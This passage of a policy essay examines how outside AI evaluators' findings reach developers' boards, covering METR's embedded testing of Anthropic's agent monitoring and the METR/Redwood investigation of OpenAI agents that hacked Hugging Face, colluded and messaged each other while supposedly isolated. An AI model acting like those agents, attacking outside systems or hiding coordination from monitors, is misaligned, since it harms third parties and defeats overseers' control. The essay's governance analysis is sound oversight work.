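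The harder argument to answer is that a developer fearing a damaging report can refuse to cooperate or share less, leaving an evaluator that is freer to publish with less to write about. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' industry body, leaves that choice open in its technical report on outside assessments, which endorses them "where appropriate". METR had private incident reports to draw on for its Frontier Risk Report, and companies would have a reason to report fewer incidents if they expected every one to be published.

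However, a report that a company can block gives the public little assurance when it is most needed. Most of the evaluations published so far concluded that the model's risk was limited, so developers had little reason to suppress them. An evaluator that found a model too dangerous to release would need permission to publish just when the developer had the most money at stake. Informal understandings have worked well so far, but that doesn't show whether developers would honor them in that situation.

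Developers could also play evaluators off against each other. If METR insisted on a right to publish, a developer could hire a less demanding evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, has tried to prevent this with a common standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in third-party evaluations. Brundage and colleagues likewise recommend standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for favourable auditors. They also propose a supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees US financial auditors, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

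Their paper also asks for audit reports to state their scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and how much assurance they provide on a four-level scale. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, which is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The proposed access includes governance records and staff interviews, so an auditor could check whether earlier findings had reached the executives and directors.

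The pilot's terms already come close to a reasonable compromise, in which the company controls its confidential information and the evaluator controls its own conclusions. The weakest term is the silent exit, which lets a company withdraw without disclosure. METR could end the right to withdraw once a company receives its private report, or keep that right but disclose that the company had left. Either change might deter a nervous company, and in early 2026 METR evidently thought it needed the concession to get four companies to join an unprecedented process. The concession is harder to justify now that the report has been published with no obvious harm to any of them. Even with either change, a company could refuse to take part unless the law required an audit.

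## What evaluators working inside the companies could report

By December 2026, outside evaluators had worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI several times. The first two engagements were at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in July and August. Embedded evaluators can find problems that a remote tester would miss, but they also learn more trade secrets, which gives the company a stronger reason to control what the evaluators publish.

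### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026 David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave Rein substantial access and made staff available throughout to answer questions and comment on his work.

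Rein found several weaknesses and described them in a 26-page report for Anthropic, the company he was evaluating. Some of his colleagues at METR received a redacted version. Anthropic therefore knew more about his findings than the rest of METR did, including the colleagues best placed to question his judgement.

METR said in a short post on 26 March that Rein had found new vulnerabilities, that Anthropic had fixed some of them, and that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. The details appeared nearly eight weeks later in the Frontier Risk Report. The delay may have given Anthropic time to fix vulnerabilities, but METR did not give that as the reason.

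Anthropic fixed one fault less than 24 hours after Rein discovered it. He must have almost immediately told someone who could change the system, presumably one of the engineers he was working with. METR names no recipient except "Anthropic" and doesn't say what would have happened if the company had declined to fix something.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that there was apparently no formal escalation route. The agreement isn't public, so they infer this from the fact that METR doesn't mention one. They thank Rein for comments on their paper, though, so he probably had a chance to correct them.

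Some of the faults had not been fixed when METR published its post. Anthropic may have thought them minor, and Rein expected security work already in progress to make one of his more worrying scenarios unlikely. But METR did not disclose who at Anthropic decided which repairs could wait. The visit was a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned, so Rein had no guaranteed way to find out whether Anthropic had fixed the rest.

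### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation.

The evaluators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

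The agreement limited the evaluators to seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR published a list of questions for investigations of this kind. The agreement left out several of them, including whether the incident was part of a broader pattern and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. A director would need most of these answers to judge whether management had the problem under control.

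OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. The investigators' report puts the start at 26 June, though nearly all the records they read were from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. The agents kept compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after that, and the investigators had no mandate to examine it.

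#### Limits on access

The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems, so they had to request it, and OpenAI shared more data several times. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

Wijk and colleagues at first had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In the second version of their report, they noted that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. They believe the larger set covers the vast majority of the relevant activity. OpenAI deserves some credit for supplying more transcripts, since it could have left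 the gap in place and let them report it. The investigators' freedom to describe the gap probably also helped them get the additional transcripts.

#### The right to redact

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general language, but it could redact any other information that wasn't already public. As the investigators describe the agreement, it did not limit redactions to trade secrets or security, so OpenAI could have removed a finding because it was embarrassing.

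When OpenAI redacted something, the two sides tried to agree on how to describe the gap. If they failed and the missing material was important, a statement at the front of the report would disclose that. The published statement says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

The private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning word for word in more than 100 places. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Readers of the public report therefore can't check every paraphrase against what the agent wrote, as readers of the private report could.

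OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. As with the Frontier Risk Report, the wish to keep companies willing to cooperate affected some drafting and redaction decisions, and the investigators disclosed this.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. The criticism of the terms is fair, but the investigators had only OpenAI's invitation, without the board's legal powers. They considered the exercise an excellent precedent, partly because OpenAI let them in while its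 own inquiry was still going on.

OpenAI had the first version of the investigators' findings by 5 August, when it invited them back to clear up questions they had raised in it. The public received the findings on 26 August, when the investigators published their 91-page report. OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day, drawing partly on their work. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and could not confirm its claims. Their account of the terms doesn't identify who at OpenAI read the private versions.

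### The September commitments

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators whether or not other companies did the same. Charnock and colleagues report that he promised an external team "ongoing access", desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of the internal risk-assessment teams. Amodei considered such evaluators key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices.

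He proposed that the company could redact four kinds of information:

- information that would compromise security
- legally privileged information, such as advice from the company's lawyers
- commercially sensitive information
- information that belongs to third parties and is confidential

The company could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

Commercial sensitivity is the broadest of these grounds. A company could lose customers if people learned that its monitoring often fails, so that finding is in one sense commercially sensitive. Amodei's exclusion presumably prevents a company from using that argument. A finding that is both unfavourable and dangerous to publish, such as an unfixed weakness in the company's defences, is harder to handle. The company could reasonably remove the details but not the conclusion.

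Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues don't attribute any redaction terms to him. They add that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the approach. In describing these statements, they don't mention who inside a company would receive the findings.

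### What the companies had agreed by December

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company, as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet.

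The agreement with METR took longer. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, cites a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

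Anthropic announced the arrangement the next day. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They can publish findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture among the permitted redactions. If that list is nearly complete, it is narrower than Amodei's, because it covers certain architecture details rather than commercially sensitive information in general.

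METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact carefully, since a complaint from METR could attract more attention than the removed text would have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

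These terms apply only to METR so far. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
2. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.
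3. Evaluators in the third tier have access like an employee's and similar publication rights to those in the second.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that evaluators must be independent of the developer and should not, for example, hold its shares or receive its funding. It's hard to see how Accenture could meet this condition while Anthropic pays for its work. Perhaps the condition applies only to some tiers. By mid-October, Anthropic described its partnerships other than the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

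#### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI moved more slowly. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Their work resembled Rein's visit to Anthropic more than the lasting presence Amodei had promised.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded evaluations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's account of its terms. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

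This is a clear improvement on the July agreement, under which OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. But Apollo accepted an unusual restriction. It can't publish what it learns in discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a third of last month's safety alerts went unread. Apollo can report the figure if it finds the alert records. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The public would learn that something was missing, but perhaps not that it concerned unread alerts. The quoted restriction covers only publication, so it would not by itself stop Apollo from telling a senior executive or the board what the engineer said.

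thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI's announcement offers "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs, and employee-level access would be broader. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. They may turn out to be a first step towards it, as thezvi hopes, since OpenAI calls this the first phase.

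None of these accounts names either company's board of directors as a recipient of the findings. The full agreements are unpublished and might name the board. But if Apollo and METR had won the right to report to directors, they would have had good reason to mention it, because it would have made their work more credible.

### Four levels of public disclosure

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, published their paper in September, before these agreements. They compare four levels of public disclosure.

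| What evaluators disclose | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Secrets and weaknesses stay private, so developers may be more willing to take part | Nobody outside can judge the work, and the developer faces no public pressure to act |
| That an assessment took place, with its purpose and dates | The public knows that outsiders examined the company | Readers may wrongly take this as proof that the company's practices are adequate |
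| A summary of findings, limits and recommendations | Readers learn the main results, and the report takes less work to prepare and review | Readers cannot check the evidence |
| A detailed report with evidence and reasoning | Readers can tell well-supported conclusions from tentative ones | The report takes more work, may reveal secrets, and can lead to longer disputes over redactions |

METR's March post about Anthropic was a brief summary, and its May report added much of the detail. The OpenAI investigation ended in a detailed report, which Charnock and colleagues cite as a useful precedent, though they object to the company's broad right to redact. They conclude that longer reports matter less than clear commitments about what evaluators will disclose and a guarantee that developers can't block the findings.

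They do discuss a compromise for companies that would otherwise refuse to take part. An exit clause could let the developer block the release of the findings, while the evaluator would still disclose the purpose and dates of the engagement. Unlike the silent exit in METR's Frontier Risk Report pilot, this would leave a public record of the engagement.

Their own, stricter recommendation is that evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter, keep editorial control, and state whether any redactions are material to their conclusions. The developer should then say publicly which recommendations it will adopt and when, and why it rejects the rest. A director could check what management had told her against both documents, though she would still be reading redacted findings.

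### Four levels of escalation

When discussing publication, Charnock and colleagues assume that evaluators will first give their full findings to relevant staff at the developer. They don't examine in detail whether to include only a few designated people or the whole company, but they compare four ways of handling a serious or unresolved finding.

#### No formal procedure

Without a formal procedure, the developer deals with findings through its existing processes. This puts little burden on a company that is volunteering, but nothing ensures that the findings will reach senior decision-makers, and an evaluator who thinks the response is inadequate has no agreed way to object.

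Both early engagements seem to fit this description. At Anthropic, the arrangement worked well for the fault that the company fixed within a day. The account of the OpenAI terms doesn't mention an escalation route either, although the investigators could describe the terms only in general language. They would also have struggled to use such a route, because an evaluator needs to know how the company has responded before complaining that the response is inadequate, and OpenAI's planned repairs were outside their mandate.

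#### A senior safety employee

The agreement could require evaluators to send their findings to a designated senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be formally accountable for the response. This arrangement fits easily into existing company structures and reduces the risk that a finding stays with the team whose work the evaluators criticised. But the employee may have reasons to play down bad news, or may lack the authority to insist on an expensive fix.

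At Anthropic, this rule would have made one person responsible for the faults still unresolved on 26 March, but it probably wouldn't have affected the quick repair. At OpenAI, the designated employee would have received the private report with all its quotations. If she was also responsible for the safeguards that had failed, she would have been reviewing criticism of her own work, and the evaluators would have needed to be able to contact someone above her.

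#### A board-level body

At the third level, findings go first to management, and evaluators can take significant or unresolved ones to the board or a similar body. Charnock and colleagues give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as examples. Directors can overrule an executive who prefers to wait, but only if they are independent enough and have the power to compel action. The agreement also needs a threshold for escalation, which the paper does not specify.

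Rein's findings might not have qualified for reporting, because he found real weaknesses but none that severely undermined Anthropic's main safety claims. The unfixed weaknesses could have qualified later if the company had neglected them, but Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who leave may not discover this until their next visit. This is one of the better arguments for keeping evaluators inside companies continuously.

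The OpenAI case would have met almost any threshold, since about 700 of the company's agents had taken part in an attack on another business. The directors surely heard about the attack anyway, but a right to the investigators' private report would have given them an account that management had not written, about three weeks before the public received the redacted version. They could also have asked why the agreement excluded the safeguards and the planned repairs, and widened its scope while the investigators were still returning to the building.

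A company's lawyers might advise against giving the board a written report, because it could end up as evidence in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues note that a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. That risk is a poor reason to leave the directors uninformed, but the company could take legal advice about how to deliver the report.

The paper recommends that evaluators' findings go to a senior safety employee now, and that serious or unresolved concerns then go to the board or another oversight body. It is the only text on embedded assessments discussed here that names a board as a recipient, and its recommendations are not binding.

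#### A government body

Evaluators could also send a government body a largely unredacted report written specifically about a particularly serious finding. The agreement would name the recipient and define the threshold for reporting, such as a potential breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety. A government body may have powers to investigate or to order repairs when the company's own procedures have failed. Such reporting might deter companies from volunteering, so Charnock and colleagues treat it as a later step that may be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary.

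Nothing METR published about Anthropic suggests that Rein's findings would have justified going to the government. The case for doing so is much stronger in the OpenAI incident, which involved unauthorised access to another company's systems. OpenAI had already described the attack at a security conference on 5 August, so officials didn't need the evaluators to tell them it had happened, but the material that OpenAI kept out of the public report would have been useful to them.

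Anthropic compares METR's new role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Both have desks and laptops at the companies they examine, but bank examiners work for a regulator and report to it. METR's team does not work for a government agency, and the published accounts describe no agreed way for it to report to one. Charnock and colleagues recommend whistleblower protection for evaluators in that position, including exceptions to their confidentiality agreements, so that they could report a serious danger to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer.

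## What company documents say directors receive

No published terms for embedded evaluators give them a right to report to a company's directors, so what directors learn about outside findings depends mostly on the company's own rules. Those rules appear in safety frameworks, announcements about board committees and, in OpenAI's case, an agreement with the state of California.

Most of this evidence is promises. A company's claim that it kept a promise is better evidence, and independent confirmation would be better still. A director's sworn testimony comes close to independent confirmation because lying under oath is a crime, though the director still has a stake in the company's reputation.

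### The written rules at six companies

This table lists what companies have promised to do. The OpenAI row draws on several documents from 2023 to 2025. The other rows describe safety frameworks in force during 2025, and later versions may differ.

| Company | Board-level body | What the company must send it | Outside findings | Evaluator's report or management's summary | When | Power to delay a release |
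|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | Briefings on safety evaluations and any reports it asks for; its chair also gets the company board's safety papers | Not mentioned in the rules on directors | Management's briefing | For major releases, with no deadline | Yes |
| Anthropic | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The decision to deploy, the capability report and comments on it | "Any external feedback" | Probably the feedback itself | Before deployment | Board: yes. Trust: only through the directors it elects |
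| Google DeepMind | None named | Nothing specified | Outsiders may contribute, but no route to directors | Not specified | Not specified | General authority only |
| Meta | None named | Nothing specified | Outsiders may contribute, but no route to directors | Not specified | Not specified | General authority only |
| Microsoft | The board, in general terms | Nothing specified | Outsiders may contribute, but no route to directors | Not specified | Not specified | General authority only |
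| xAI | None named | Nothing specified | Outsiders may contribute, but no route to directors | Not specified | Not specified | General authority only |

The last four companies leave release decisions to management. At Google DeepMind, councils of senior staff review the company's response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. At Meta, a leadership team can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates receive an assessment of the model's capabilities and a recommendation, then make the final decision. Microsoft also places its framework under internal audit and board oversight but does not specify which results the board sees.

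The gaps in the table are weak evidence about what directors receive in practice. A board has general authority over management, so directors can ask for an evaluator's report whether or not a framework mentions them. Directors of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, may have read every outside report on its Gemini models. A safety framework mainly explains how a company tests models and decides on releases, and its rules about board papers may well be elsewhere. But a director who never saw a finding could not use any of these four frameworks to show that management had broken a promise.

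Even when management has a duty to brief directors, the briefing may leave out important findings. OpenAI's management could have accurately told the committee that Apollo found GPT-5.5 did not deliberately fail its tests, but left out Apollo's finding that the model often suspected its alignment was being tested. This could happen without any bad motive, because a summary of several evaluations leaves out most of their contents. A director can notice such an omission only by reading the evaluator's report or talking to someone who has read it.

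### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have received 54%.

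The median score for risk governance was 20%. This category covers board-level oversight, decision-making, internal advice and challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency, so the score does not specifically measure how well companies share results with their boards. A company could raise its score by appointing a risk officer, without sending its directors any results.

Two of the study's results bear on whether a board can learn of bad news without depending on the team it embarrasses. An executive risk officer could report it to the board, but the median score for having one was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role. Internal auditors could also report it, but seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues add that most companies attach phrases such as "as appropriate"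 to their most important decisions and leave it unclear who has the final say.

The study measured written commitments, so a company whose directors see everything by custom could still score badly. It also measured whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The paper describes both limitations. The scores predate the 2026 revisions.

Governance also had the widest gap of any category between the median and the best practice among peers, 20% against 75%. The paper suggests that companies can copy governance arrangements from older industries, while parts of AI risk analysis still need to be invented. If so, a rule that outside reports go to the board should be among the easier improvements, because it needs no new science. Companies would have to be willing to let directors see criticism that management has not edited.

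### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's directors have complained before that they were told too little. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness. But Courthouse News reports that other former board members also said they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes.

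OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its December 2023 policy on severe risks, said that an internal Safety Advisory Group would review safety reports and send them to the company's leadership and the board at the same time. This was a strong promise to the board, since management could not hold a report back while it prepared a summary.

In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board. According to The Decoder, its first members were Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, who chairs it; Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. The committee could delay launches over safety concerns. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Peters in The Verge, it would also "be briefed by company leadership on safety evaluations for major model releases". OpenAI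 also promised regular reports on technical assessments but did not specify whether these included assessments by outsiders.

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework lets the committee review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The right to demand a report is useful to directors who know the report exists. Under the 2023 rule, the advisory group would have sent it to them without being asked.

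#### The conditions set by California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let this go ahead on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is more than a statement of intent, since it gives a San Francisco court jurisdiction over disputes. It contains these terms on safety:

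- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an "effective approval right", set out in a separate contract, over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees.
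- The chair receives everything regularly shared with the company's board, and any additional information that board gets on AI safety and security.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only its mission and not the financial interests of stockholders.

Delaware's conditions are similar. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes them as entitling Kolter to "all director information regarding safety and security". In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), he included everyday safety problems with widely used systems in that subject, as well as existential risks, so a test of how a chatbot affects people's mental health could fall within the committee's work.

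This term entitles Kolter, as chair, only to the information that the company's board receives. If executives send that board an evaluator's full report, he gets it too. If they send only two slides about the report, he gets just those slides, and he gets nothing under this term if they send the board nothing.

The memorandum does not mention outside evaluators. Its full text is public, so this is good evidence that California did not use it to secure delivery of their reports. But two related documents remain unpublished: the nonprofit board's September 2024 resolution on the committee's powers, and the contract that creates the committee's approval right. Either might list the material the committee must see. OpenAI has to give California the contract, so at least one state official should be able to check whether it does.

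A committee's right to approve safety decisions may matter more than its right to information, because it can withhold approval until it has read whatever it considers necessary, including an evaluator's own words. The company must also give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, models and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

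The committee could presumably use this to obtain an assistant who reads outside reports in full. It might even obtain model access for an evaluator it chose, who would report to the committee rather than to management, but there is no public evidence that it has tried to do either.

#### Doubts about the committee's independence and capacity

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The two boards also have nearly the same members. Delaware required at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

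Overlap can help results reach the committee, because a member who also sits on the company's board gets that board's papers directly, without relying on Kolter's special right. The disadvantage is that the same person helps run the company whose launches the committee may have to stop.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by two advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring, found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are all part-time directors. The independent report on the Hugging Face attack alone ran to 91 pages. Without staff, a part-time director will probably rely on management's account of such a document even if she has the original.

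Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. He founded the research group that METR grew out of and later led AI safety work at the US institute, so he can presumably read a technical evaluation without help. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he hoped to provide expertise, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". If he stays off the company's board, he would also meet the requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

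#### Weaker wording in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with Californian and European rules. Under the older Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with third parties to evaluate models and test safeguards. Not For Private Gain points out that under the newer policy, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The older policy remains in force, so the new wording doesn't show that OpenAI has stopped using outside evaluators. But the newer policy, which can lead to penalties under California law if OpenAI breaks it, makes the use of outsiders optional, so directors may have no outside findings to receive.

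OpenAI also describes the committee's role loosely. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, says that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. Taken literally, "may" allows a decision to go ahead without either body. The sentence is probably a loose summary of a firmer procedure, since California's terms give the committee an approval right that a blog post cannot remove.

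Findings from the four outside assessors who signed agreements with OpenAI that month could reach the committee indirectly. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by thezvi, their first assessments will complement the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. If the committee reads the safety cases, it should see at least how OpenAI's staff interpreted the findings.

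### Evidence that OpenAI's directors received anything

OpenAI claimed in September 2024 that the committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment for the release of o1, then available as a preview. OpenAI added on its web page for the o1 system card that they had approved the release. Both claims concern OpenAI's own assessment and don't show that directors saw findings from the British or American institutes, whose joint report on the full version of o1 appeared three months later.

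Better evidence comes from Kolter's testimony in the Musk case on 12 May 2026, which Not For Private Gain quotes from the trial transcript. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, which also led to delays. He recalled no pushback when the committee used its authority.

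This partly answers Weissman, since the committee has evidently slowed some releases. It also shows that the committee conducts a final review and that management's first set of papers sometimes doesn't satisfy it. In the quoted remarks, Kolter does not identify the models, the dates or the data the committee wanted. The committee might have asked for more of OpenAI's own test results or for an evaluator's full report, and only a request for the report would be evidence that directors received outside findings.

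#### The Hugging Face attack

Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has assigned the committee to oversee its investigation of the attack. The directors have therefore presumably received a good deal of material since July, and by 26 August they could read the public version of METR and Redwood's report. No one has publicly confirmed that they received the fuller private version.

It is also unclear what the committee knew beforehand. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed the evaluations. No published account establishes whether anyone told the committee about these events as they happened.

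The gap was in internal reporting, since no outside evaluator was involved at that stage. But staff who did not recognise their own warning signs might also fail to recognise that an evaluator's warning should go to the board. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain, in the annual public report that California's terms require, how the committee learned of each incident.

#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

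In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In its November post, OpenAI cited the decision as an example of pacing its releases but did not attribute it to the committee.

The decision cannot be one of the two formal delays Kolter described, because he testified four months earlier. The committee may have ordered this one too, or management may have acted before the model reached the committee. OpenAI's silence doesn't settle the matter, because the company had a reason to credit the committee, which critics wanted proof was working, and a reason to present the delay as management's own good judgement. The shelving is good evidence that someone senior received worrying results and acted on them, but not that this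 person was a director or that the results came from outside.

OpenAI announced its pauses in training that summer and autumn as its own decisions. Here too, it is unclear whether the committee demanded them, approved them or simply heard about them.

#### A letter that bypassed management

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote an open letter to the committee and two advisory bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation, so at least one person who dealt directly with the investigators has written to the directors without going through management. The letter is mainly about the dismissals and the freedom to work with outside experts, so it does not replace the investigators' report.

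The researchers argued that conduct once considered normal at OpenAI had become grounds for dismissal, and that colleagues were now afraid to work openly with outsiders. OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had never fired anyone for raising safety concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement). Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence from OpenAI's internal inquiry.

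Whichever side is right, the dispute may affect what directors hear. An engineer who works with METR may see a finding that management leaves out of its briefing. If she isn't sure whether sending it to Kolter would breach a confidentiality policy, she will probably keep it to herself. OpenAI could remove the doubt with a written rule that staff may always send outside findings to the committee.

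### Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once contained the most specific rule at any of the six companies. The first version, in September 2023, required Anthropic to promptly share the results of its main safety evaluations with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

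The 2024 and 2025 versions went further. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model after reading a capability report, which set out the evidence on whether the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. If they decided to deploy it, they first had to give the board and the trust their decision, the report, and any feedback from inside or outside the company.

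This rule named the recipients, set the order of events and covered outside opinion, but it had gaps. "External feedback" could mean only experts' comments on the capability report, in which case a separate test report from the British institute might not have counted. The rule set no minimum notice, so an email sent an hour before the launch would have complied. The executives had to inform the directors but did not need their approval.

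Anthropic's old rule on capability reports required it to send outside feedback to its board before a launch. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, which it publishes periodically, so the old rule doesn't establish what the company now owes its directors and trustees. But because a frontier developer once accepted such a duty, it is harder for others to call it unworkable.

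#### Outside reviews of the Risk Reports

Getting METR's reviews of these reports to the board is less of a problem because METR publishes them. Any director or trustee could read, in METR's words, its conclusion that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research.

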